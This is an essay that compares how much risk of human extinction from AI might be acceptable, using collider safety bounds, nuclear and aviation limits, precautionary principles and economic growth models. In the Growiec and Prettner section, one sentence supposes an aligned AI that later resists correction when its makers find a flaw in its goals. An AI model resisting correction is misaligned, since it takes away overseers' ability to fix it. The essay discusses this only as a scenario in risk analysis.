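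These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. But the physicists misjudged what the bounds meant. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues claimed it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, 50 million runs of ten years each would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

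Kent proposed testing such bounds by asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk really were that high. Like Gowers, he multiplied the probability by the number of people alive, then about six billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Brookhaven bound means 60,000. Societies usually pay extra to avoid large losses, so a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number. Kent thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it were certain to kill 120 people. By his reasoning, a risk of 1 in 50 million was therefore too high, and the bound alone should not have reassured anyone.

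Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without doing so, he would need another way to distinguish a 1 in 50 million chance of killing one person from the same chance of killing everybody.

Kent also worked out what limit would be consistent with British guidance on burying solid nuclear waste. He took the guidance to forbid a chance of more than 1 in a million a year of killing about five people, which is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a catastrophe that kills six billion gives

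0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15 a year

or about one in a quadrillion. He then added future generations. If ten billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth has left, extinction prevents about 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number alive today, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year. Kent argued that the acceptable risk should be well below even these figures.

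Kent's 10^-15 is about 1,200 times stricter than the extended British criterion, although both scale in proportion to deaths. The difference arises almost entirely because Kent started from a rule for nuclear waste instead of Canvey Island. His 10^-22 is close to the Dutch result by coincidence, since the Dutch rule reflects aversion to large accidents, while Kent was counting people not yet born. His comparison with 120 certain deaths is more convincing than either of his numbers because it does not depend on which industrial rule one starts from.

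Some people told Kent that such strict limits would make progress impossible. He replied that nobody had seriously tried to meet them, and that more theory and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on collider risk considerably. For a different feared disaster, in which a collision makes empty space unstable, Busza and colleagues put the chance below 2 × 10^-36, because cosmic rays had already caused so many collisions without harm. AI Impacts doubts this figure, since people could only gather such evidence in a universe that had survived. AI developers lack even this kind of evidence, because nature has never produced a superintelligence.

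Biologists were in a more similar position in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and his colleagues persuaded him to stop. In 1974, a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on certain experiments, and biologists observed it even though some of them disagreed. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the work resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Berg later said that the committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". The biologists never set a numerical limit on risk. They stopped until they had agreed on precautions, then relaxed the guidelines gradually as experiments turned out to be safe.

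### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed a numerical limit on extinction risk from AI. Whitworth's late 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes him reasoning from nuclear power. If people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, Russell said, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. At today's population, that is 8 to 82 expected deaths a year.

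Russell's range makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, a small difference given how much more harm extinction would do. If a meltdown eventually killed 100 people, extinction would kill 82 million times as many, and a limit set in proportion to deaths would be about 10^-15 a year, the same as Kent's. Russell's range is also 820 to 8,200 times looser than the extended British criterion, though still far stricter than the limits on individual risk.

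Russell also gave a different justification in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes a version of Russell's argument in which the accepted risk of a meltdown is 1 in a million, but the limit for extinction is still 1 in 100 million. The comparison with asteroids therefore seems to support his number better than the comparison with reactors does.

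His statements about how far AI exceeds the limit vary as well. He told Whitworth that present systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he put the factor at 10 to 50 million. A 10% chance of extinction is ten million times Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million, but this compares a total risk with a yearly limit. If the 10% covers a decade, as Evan Hubinger's estimate does, the yearly risk is about 1%, or about a million times the limit.

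The gap remains large with much lower estimates. The superforecasters' median answers imply a yearly chance of about 0.02% to 0.04% that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Even if only one in a hundred of those catastrophes ended in extinction, the yearly risk would be roughly 200 to 400 times Russell's looser limit.

Russell wants developers to prove that a system's risk is below the limit before they release it. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would block all systems except those with the required safety properties, as regulators do with aeroplanes and medicines.

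### The natural rate of extinction

Kent cites figures that put the chance of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at about 1 in 100 million a year. Because some people might survive the impact, he estimates the risk of extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, the same range as Russell's. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 1 in a billion a year. The main CERN bound works out at 1 in 500 million a year, which narrowly fails the test, and the weakest Brookhaven bound is 1,000 times too high.

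A natural benchmark is attractive because it concerns extinction directly, which avoids extrapolating from smaller hazards such as filling stations. But asteroids are only one natural danger. expanding.mind's *The Precipice*, an outline of a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives at most about 0.05% per century for all natural extinction risks, based on the fossil record. That is 1 in 200,000 a year, or 500 to 5,000 times the asteroid figure. An AI risk of 1 in a million a year would pass a test based on Ord's total but fail the asteroid test by a factor of 1,000.

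Ord's figure is also a ceiling, so the true rate may be much lower. Such ceilings are based on the reasoning that a species that has lasted a long time is unlikely to have faced a high risk all along. If humans had faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been only about 1 in 500 million. With a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, it would have been 37%, so we can't rule out a risk of that size just because humans have survived for 200,000 years.

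Kent's main objection is that one risk does not justify adding another. He points out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying the deaths were hardly noticeable among all the others. People also monitor asteroids rather than just tolerating the risk. According to the outline of Ord's book, astronomers now track more than 99% of the large ones that come near the Earth. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". That may explain why people worry less about an old danger from space than a new one from a laboratory, but it does not show that the new one is acceptable at the same level of risk.

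A regulator could still use the natural rate as a baseline without letting each new technology add that much risk. One technology as risky as asteroids would bring the combined risk to twice that of asteroids alone, and ten would bring it to eleven times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals let a reactor add only 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. The same proportion of the asteroid risk would be a limit of between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a trillion a year, close to the extended British criterion.

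### What the comparisons leave out

None of these calculations includes what people might gain from AI. A reactor supplies electricity that other power stations could supply, and a collider mainly produces knowledge. AI might cure diseases and make everyone much richer, so a limit borrowed from reactors or colliders could be far too strict. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if humanity learned the answers to its greatest questions in return. AI Impacts calculates that a 2% risk of extinction equals about 160 million expected deaths.

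Kent concedes that weighing risks against benefits might show his limit of 10^-15 to be too strict, since even basic physics could lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But he does not think this objection affects his comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people would have refused to sacrifice 120 bystanders even for the collider's benefits. He adds that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, so anyone who relies on them has to argue for them openly.

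The same comparison is possible for AI. A 1% chance of extinction corresponds to 82 million expected deaths, so we can ask whether people would accept that many certain deaths for what AI might bring. Some might, if it saved even more lives. Many would probably refuse, and they wouldn't need to believe that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

The industrial limits also agree about high risks, though they differ widely on low ones. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1% a year, which is ten times HSE's limit for workers and 100 times its limit for the public. Those are among the loosest limits in the British system, and HSE expects the operator of a chemical site to reduce a risk above them "almost irrespective of cost". The forecasting experts' estimates are closer to the public limit, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. They imply that each person's yearly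 risk is between 0.6 and 9 in 10,000, depending on how many people a catastrophe would kill. A developer who believes Hubinger's figure therefore cannot defend the risk by citing what nuclear or chemical regulators already tolerate, and would have to ask for an exception to their rules based on AI's benefits.

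## The argument that no chance of extinction may be tolerated

Some people would refuse AI developers any such exception, because they think nobody should trade a chance of human extinction for cures or wealth. The usual name for this position is zero tolerance, but people use the phrase for at least three different claims:

- Nobody may take an action that has any chance of causing extinction.
- No benefit can make up for an increase in the chance of extinction.
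- Nobody may go ahead with a dangerous technology until they have shown that its chance of causing extinction is negligible.

These three claims (the total ban, the no-compensation claim and the burden-of-proof claim) lead to different decisions. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity. A spacecraft could push it away, but the push has a one in a million chance of turning a miss into a hit. The total ban forbids the mission. The no-compensation claim allows it, because the mission lowers the overall chance of extinction.

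Suppose an AI system would cure cancer but has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. Someone who holds the no-compensation claim has to refuse the cure, while someone who holds only the burden-of-proof claim could accept it if the developer can prove the figure and one in a billion counts as negligible. Stuart Russell's position is similar to the latter, as he demands proof that a system's risk is below 1 in 100 million a year.

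### Whether any benefit can compensate

The argument for the no-compensation claim runs as follows:

1. Extinction is a different kind of loss from the deaths of many people, not just a larger number of deaths.
2. Nobody can repair extinction afterwards or compensate anyone for it.
3. No ordinary benefit, such as wealth or better health, is comparable with a loss of that kind.
4. Therefore no ordinary benefit can justify raising the chance of extinction, however slightly.

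*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, gives a common reason for the first premise. Extinction would end everyone's lives and also destroy human history, heritage and whatever humanity might still have achieved. A disaster that killed everybody and one that spared 8,200 people would have death tolls that differ by one part in a million, but only the second would leave anyone to read an old book or raise a child. This difference is real, though its size depends partly on how much the lives of future people count, which philosophers dispute. Being a different kind of loss also doesn't make extinction impossible to compare with other losses. Losing a hand is a different kind of loss from losing a month's pay, but people weigh one against the other when they take a job in a sawmill.

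The premise about repair also appears in international agreements. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). The drafters treated irreversible damage as a reason to act early, but not at any cost.

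The second premise is true, and it sets extinction apart from ordinary accidents. Every individual death is also irreversible, and regulators tolerate small risks of death, but after a fatal accident at work the employer can pay the victim's family and engineers can fix the machine. *The Paradox of Doom* adds that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, which does not help against extinction. Much of the premise also applies to a permanent loss of control over AI.

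Irreversibility is mainly a reason to wait. A society that postpones a dangerous technology can still build it later, when it knows more, but extinction cannot be undone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *‘We simply do not know’* that waiting may let people estimate a previously unknown probability. He adds that waiting can also cause losses. Some of those losses are irreversible too, since a cure that arrives late does nothing for people who have already died. Irreversibility therefore justifies giving up a lot for the sake of caution, but not an unlimited amount.

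The third premise is that extinction and ordinary benefits are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures both. Stefánsson (2018) replies in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that people can still rank such things in clear cases. He imagines scoring lives from 1 to 10 for pleasure and for freedom. There may be no answer to whether a life with 4 for pleasure and 6 for freedom is better than one with 6 and 4. But a life with 10 for pleasure and 2 for freedom could still be at least as good as one with 2 and 3. Similarly, a huge benefit might outweigh a minute increase in the chance of catastrophe, even if nobody can say exactly how much benefit it takes to outweigh a given risk.

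Stefánsson also observes that most people happily endorse AI research despite the warnings, because it might reduce road deaths and improve medical diagnosis. This is weak evidence, since many of them probably do not believe the warnings. He considers the view that no trade-off is ever acceptable too implausible to discuss seriously, and admits he has little hope of persuading anyone who holds it.

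Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about extinction itself and the conclusion is about a chance of it. Most people would not agree to die tomorrow for any sum of money, yet they risk death by crossing a busy road to buy milk. The argument needs a further premise, that if a benefit cannot compensate for a loss, it cannot compensate for any chance of that loss.

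*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who accept a chance of extinction once, because the benefits look good, will accept another later for the same reason, and that repeated risks make extinction nearly certain. If they promise to stop at some later date, they can postpone that date again. The essay concludes that humanity has to start refusing such risks now. It makes exceptions for an AI that would lower the total risk of extinction and for a case where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

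This shows that nobody should keep accepting risks of the same size for ever. But people could set a fixed limit on the total risk instead of a limit of zero. If they allow a total risk of 1 in 10,000 for all time, and each new technology may use up at most half of what is left, the combined risk never exceeds 1 in 10,000, however many technologies there are. One reader of the essay also objected that an AI company hopes to run the risk only once, because a successful superintelligence would bring lasting safety. The essay does have a practical point, since later generations might ignore the total and start again, but they could just as easily ignore a limit of zero.

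### When every option carries some risk

A ban on any action that could lead to extinction fails because almost every action could. A doctor who saves a child cannot rule out that the child will grow up to build a doomsday weapon. Refusing to act could also end in extinction, for example if an asteroid arrives and nobody has prepared for it. The ban therefore forbids every option and gives no guidance. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) reports a similar criticism of strong precautionary principles, that they ignore the risks of harm in every policy, including the cautious ones.

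Some people express the ban by treating extinction as an infinite loss. If an option has benefit B and a chance p of causing a loss L, its expected value is

B − pL

When L is infinite, this is minus infinity for any p above zero, so a reckless AI programme with a 1 in 2 chance of killing everyone gets the same score as a careful one with a 1 in a trillion chance.

People who hold the no-compensation claim can avoid this by ranking options by their chance of extinction first, and considering benefits only when two options are exactly equal. The careful programme then wins. But exact ties are rare, so nearly every decision would depend on tiny differences in extinction risk. Suppose a vaccine would save a million lives a year but raise the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 0.0082 expected deaths. Someone who thought extinction a million times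 worse than the deaths it involves would count this as 8,200 deaths and still approve the vaccine. Under the no-compensation claim, we would have to refuse it. And because nobody can estimate differences of one in a trillion, most such decisions would be based on guesses.

### Ignoring negligible risks

The usual reply is to ignore sufficiently small chances of extinction. According to Hopster, all scholars who work on precaution seem to agree that it applies only to realistic threats. This answers the objection about the doctor and the child. But Stefánsson proves that a cut-off creates other problems if the regulator also accepts some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits.

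A regulator could ignore any difference in extinction risk between options that is below, say, one in a million. Suppose a company then offers three AI models, each more useful than the one before but riskier by 0.6 in a million. The regulator prefers model 2 to model 1 and model 3 to model 2, because the extra risk is too small to count. But model 3 is riskier than model 1 by 1.2 in a million, so the regulator prefers model 1 to model 3, which means that for every model there is another it prefers.

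Alternatively, the regulator could ignore any risk below a fixed level, say one in a million per model. Ten models with a risk of 0.5 in a million each would then all pass, although their combined risk of about 5 in a million exceeds that level. Stefánsson shows that this conflict can arise even when the separate risks do not interact. To avoid it, the regulator would have to assess all the models that anyone will ever propose together, which is impossible. The aviation rule avoids a similar problem by dividing the total allowed risk among an assumed 100 failure conditions. An AI regulator could copy this only if it had some idea of how many models to expect.

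These results show what defenders of precaution have to give up, though they do not refute precaution. Some defenders hoped that the results would not apply when probabilities are unknown or values are incommensurable, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends earlier results by the philosopher Martin Peterson to both cases.

The same difficulty arises from a different starting point in a published exchange about AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) begins with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. It then lists the ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban it. Powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

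Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 90% chance of working even after the others had failed, the chance of destruction would be 1 in 10,000 (0.1^4). To reach Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million, each would need a 99% chance. Few people could justify that much confidence in any one of the four, let alone all of them.

In a reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that whether a precautionary principle would lead governments to ban dangerous AI depends on how many decisions they consider together. Each slightly more advanced system adds little risk and may improve medicine or public services, so an official who judges one system at a time will approve it. If officials judged the whole series, they might find the total risk high enough to justify stopping development. The principle does not settle which approach is right. Vredenburgh expects politicians to think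 short-term, as they have with climate change.

Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be treating the accident's victims merely as a means.

To apply a cut-off, people also need to know which side of it a risk falls on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for a rule that would protect AI systems if they were likely enough to be conscious. If the margin of error is wide, nobody can apply the rule with confidence. Published estimates of existential risk from AI differ so widely that almost any cut-off would have some estimates above it and others below it.

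### Choosing by the worst case

People who distrust all these probabilities can use the "maximin" rule, which doesn't require any. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which you choose between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose the second gamble, as most people would.

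Maximin is a poor rule in general, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the former, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limited the rule, in a 2006 paper that builds on John Rawls's theory of justice, to cases that meet four conditions:

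- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

AI largely meets the condition that the probabilities be unknown. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. But people who cannot name a single probability may still be able to name a range. If they agreed that the chance was between 1% and 5%, they could go back to weighing costs against benefits.

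Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. It also seems realistic enough, since many AI researchers do not consider the chance negligible. Some prominent researchers disagree, but a threat can be credible without being likely.

The condition about gains fits AI least well. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, though Sunstein doubts that climate change does meet it. Someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the gains AI might bring. Whether AI meets the condition depends on which options we compare. Choosing no AI at all over superintelligence gives up enormous gains. Postponing superintelligence for 20 years of safety research, while using weaker AI systems in medicine, gives up less. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a delay more strongly than a permanent ban.

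Precautions can also be dangerous. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that arguments of this kind assume a choice between a possible catastrophe and a fairly small sacrifice, when the measures that would prevent the catastrophe may carry catastrophic risks too, and no single decision-maker is in charge of them. One example would be a ban on AI that nuclear powers enforced by threatening each other with war. If both options could realistically end in extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

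Sunstein wants a looser rule. He suggests that worst-case reasoning might lead to a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", under which governments take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. They should first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. For example, if a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, a regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein might allow it because the possible loss is small. Extinction is far worse, but he also reminds regulators that the best cases "may promise miracles". He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as an example.

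Earlier writers used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as clear cases for worst-case reasoning, but he thinks both examples now look badly out of date. Two examples do not prove much, but they suggest that people can easily overestimate how well a new technology fits the conditions for such reasoning.

A person can also be cautious while trusting the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates pessimism about unknown probabilities from an aversion to risk, and Buchak has worked out the latter in detail. In her theory, a cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. Suppose, for example, that extinction is worth 0, the present world 90 and a world with safe superintelligence 100. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, someone who simply maximises expected value would build it when

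100 × (1 − p) > 90

which means at any risk below 10%. A cautious person might square the probability of the good outcome, so that the left side becomes 100 × (1 − p)². They would accept at most about 5.1%. Someone who raised it to the tenth power would accept about 1%.

The limit depends on the values of 0, 90 and 100, which are invented. But as long as the good outcome keeps some weight and is better than the present world, greater caution lowers the acceptable risk without bringing it to zero. Buchak adds that when people choose for others without knowing their attitude to risk, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She thinks this justifies very costly measures against climate change even if the risk of disaster is fairly small.

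### Who has to prove that the risk is negligible

The burden-of-proof claim avoids many of the objections to the other two, because it permits negligible risks. It appears in a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define precaution. They wrote that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public.

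The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments examine many people who turn out to be healthy because missing a heart attack is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price infers that people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI need much stronger evidence than those who take it seriously. He was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

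His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

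Price also uses airline safety to suggest a limit for AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He regards this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk of extinction. At today's population, a risk of that size means 820 expected deaths each time someone takes it. By his own rule the limit should be far lower, since even the worst airline crash kills hundreds of people rather than billions. His argument is more convincing as a reason to investigate a risk than as a way to set a limit, because people can take a risk seriously and still decide to accept it.

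The burden-of-proof claim still needs a definition of "negligible" and a test of which technologies are dangerous enough to require proof. Without such a test, regulators could hold up harmless inventions for years. If nobody can supply the proof for superintelligence, the claim amounts to a ban until someone can, which its supporters would say is the right result.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban

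Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They think extinction is the likely result of building it with anything like present methods, a prediction they put in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case for a ban depends on that estimate rather than on zero tolerance for risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which takes its figures from Wikipedia, lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom as above 95%.

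If the chance of extinction is 95%, almost any way of weighing risks against benefits leads to a ban. In the example above, building superintelligence would be worth 5 on average and not building it 90, even to someone who is not especially risk-averse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues from high estimates, though lower than Yudkowsky's, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophic. It argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

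Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a ban depends on their estimate of the risk. If researchers learned to align superintelligence so well that the risk fell to one in a billion, the argument would no longer support one, but someone who held the no-compensation claim would still have to object. Someone who already thinks the risk is one in a billion has no reason to accept the argument now. Critics who want to answer it have to show that the estimate is far too high. It isn't enough to point out that every action carries some risk, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die.

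## The argument that some chance of extinction is worth accepting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone alive today will probably die even if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. It might also make people far richer. If the benefits are large enough, it could be reasonable to accept some chance of extinction to get them, and several authors have tried to calculate how large a chance.

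### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it runs. People can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has created, and Jones asks when they should.

Call the growth rate g and the yearly chance of extinction δ. Running the system for one more year raises consumption in all later years by g, but brings a chance δ that there will be no later years. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life, v(c), measured in multiples of a person's yearly consumption, c. Another year is worthwhile as long as

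δ × v(c) < g

so people should switch the system off when v(c) reaches g/δ.

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is about 6 for the average American. If g, the growth in consumption, is 10% a year and δ, the risk of extinction, is 1% a year, the first year of running the system brings a gain of 0.10 of a year's consumption for each future year and an expected loss of 0.06 (1% × 6). If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12, and people should never switch the system on. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

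As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so they would give up more of it for a year of life, and v rises. With δ at 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Setting today's consumption at 1 gives

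γ = 1: v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c = e^4 ≈ 55

γ = 2: v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

At 10% growth, consumption takes 40 years to increase 55-fold. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people with logarithmic utility should accept a total risk of 33%. People with a risk aversion of 2 should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%. For people with a risk aversion of 3, the total risk is about 2%.

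Jones describes his values for δ, the yearly risk of extinction from AI, as "completely made up". But Evan Hubinger's estimate also amounts to 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the decade, and nobody can rule out 2%. In Jones's model, people with logarithmic utility should accept a one in three chance of extinction if δ is 1% and no chance at all if it is 2%, a difference that no one can measure.

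### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth does

With a risk aversion of 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with unlimited consumption. If the economy would otherwise stand still, people should accept a chance x of extinction in return for unlimited wealth only if

(1 − x) × 7 > 6

which means x must be below 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring about half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to 7%.

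That figure comes from Jones's second model, in which people run the risk only once, when they first switch the system on. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
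|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

An extra year of life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. All future years together are then worth 1/0.02, or 50 present years. If AI halved the death rate, they would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Even if AI did not raise consumption, people should accept a chance x of extinction as long as (1 − x) × 67 is more than 50, which allows a risk of up to 25%.

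The case for taking a large risk depends mostly on AI extending lives through better medicine. Someone who is fairly risk-averse and expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives should accept only a few per cent risk of extinction, however rich AI would make them.

Jones leaves out two considerations that would lower these limits. The first is that safety research might reduce the risk if people waited. The second is that many people, as he acknowledges, think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He treats the two as equivalent because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases.

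### Much lower limits from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that a successful AI takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, while a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

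Their limit at a risk aversion of 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's, even though they assume faster growth. The main reason is that they set well-being at zero for someone who consumes only the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year.

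With logarithmic utility this hardly matters, because a year of life is worth about 11 times yearly consumption, not far from Jones's 6. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption, or $17 million for the same American, and with a risk aversion of 2 it is worth almost $2 billion. People pay far less than that to avoid small risks of death. With Jones's value of 6, Growiec and Prettner's model gives a highest acceptable risk of about 16% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 8% at 2. In both models, more risk-averse people should accept less risk, but the very low limits depend on an implausible value for a year of life.

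Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear later. An AI might be well aligned at first but resist correction when its makers find a mistake in its goals. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people should accept faster growth followed by certain extinction only if the extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk keeps rising as the economy grows, and nobody acts to reduce it, they should never build the system.

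### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society that accepts a risk can still spend money to reduce it. Jones examined how much to spend in a separate 2025 paper, but his earlier figures give a rough idea. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, removing a one-off 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which adds up to roughly a year of US economic output.

Growiec and Prettner calculate what people should pay to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction if they would otherwise build the AI and accept the risk. With logarithmic utility, they should pay 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so even after paying this, people would soon be back at their present standard of living. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that actual spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was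 only about $50 million in 2020.

They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their strange minimum for consumption does not undermine this conclusion, because it has little effect under the logarithmic utility they use to calculate these payments. A bigger reason for doubt is that nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk.

### Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies

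Bostrom's calculation is simpler and permits much higher risks. He adopts a person-affecting view, under which an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and he counts only people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live around 1,400 more years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy if

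(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60). If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky heart surgery. A patient who will die within months without an operation may reasonably accept a high chance of dying during it, while a healthy person would refuse the same odds.

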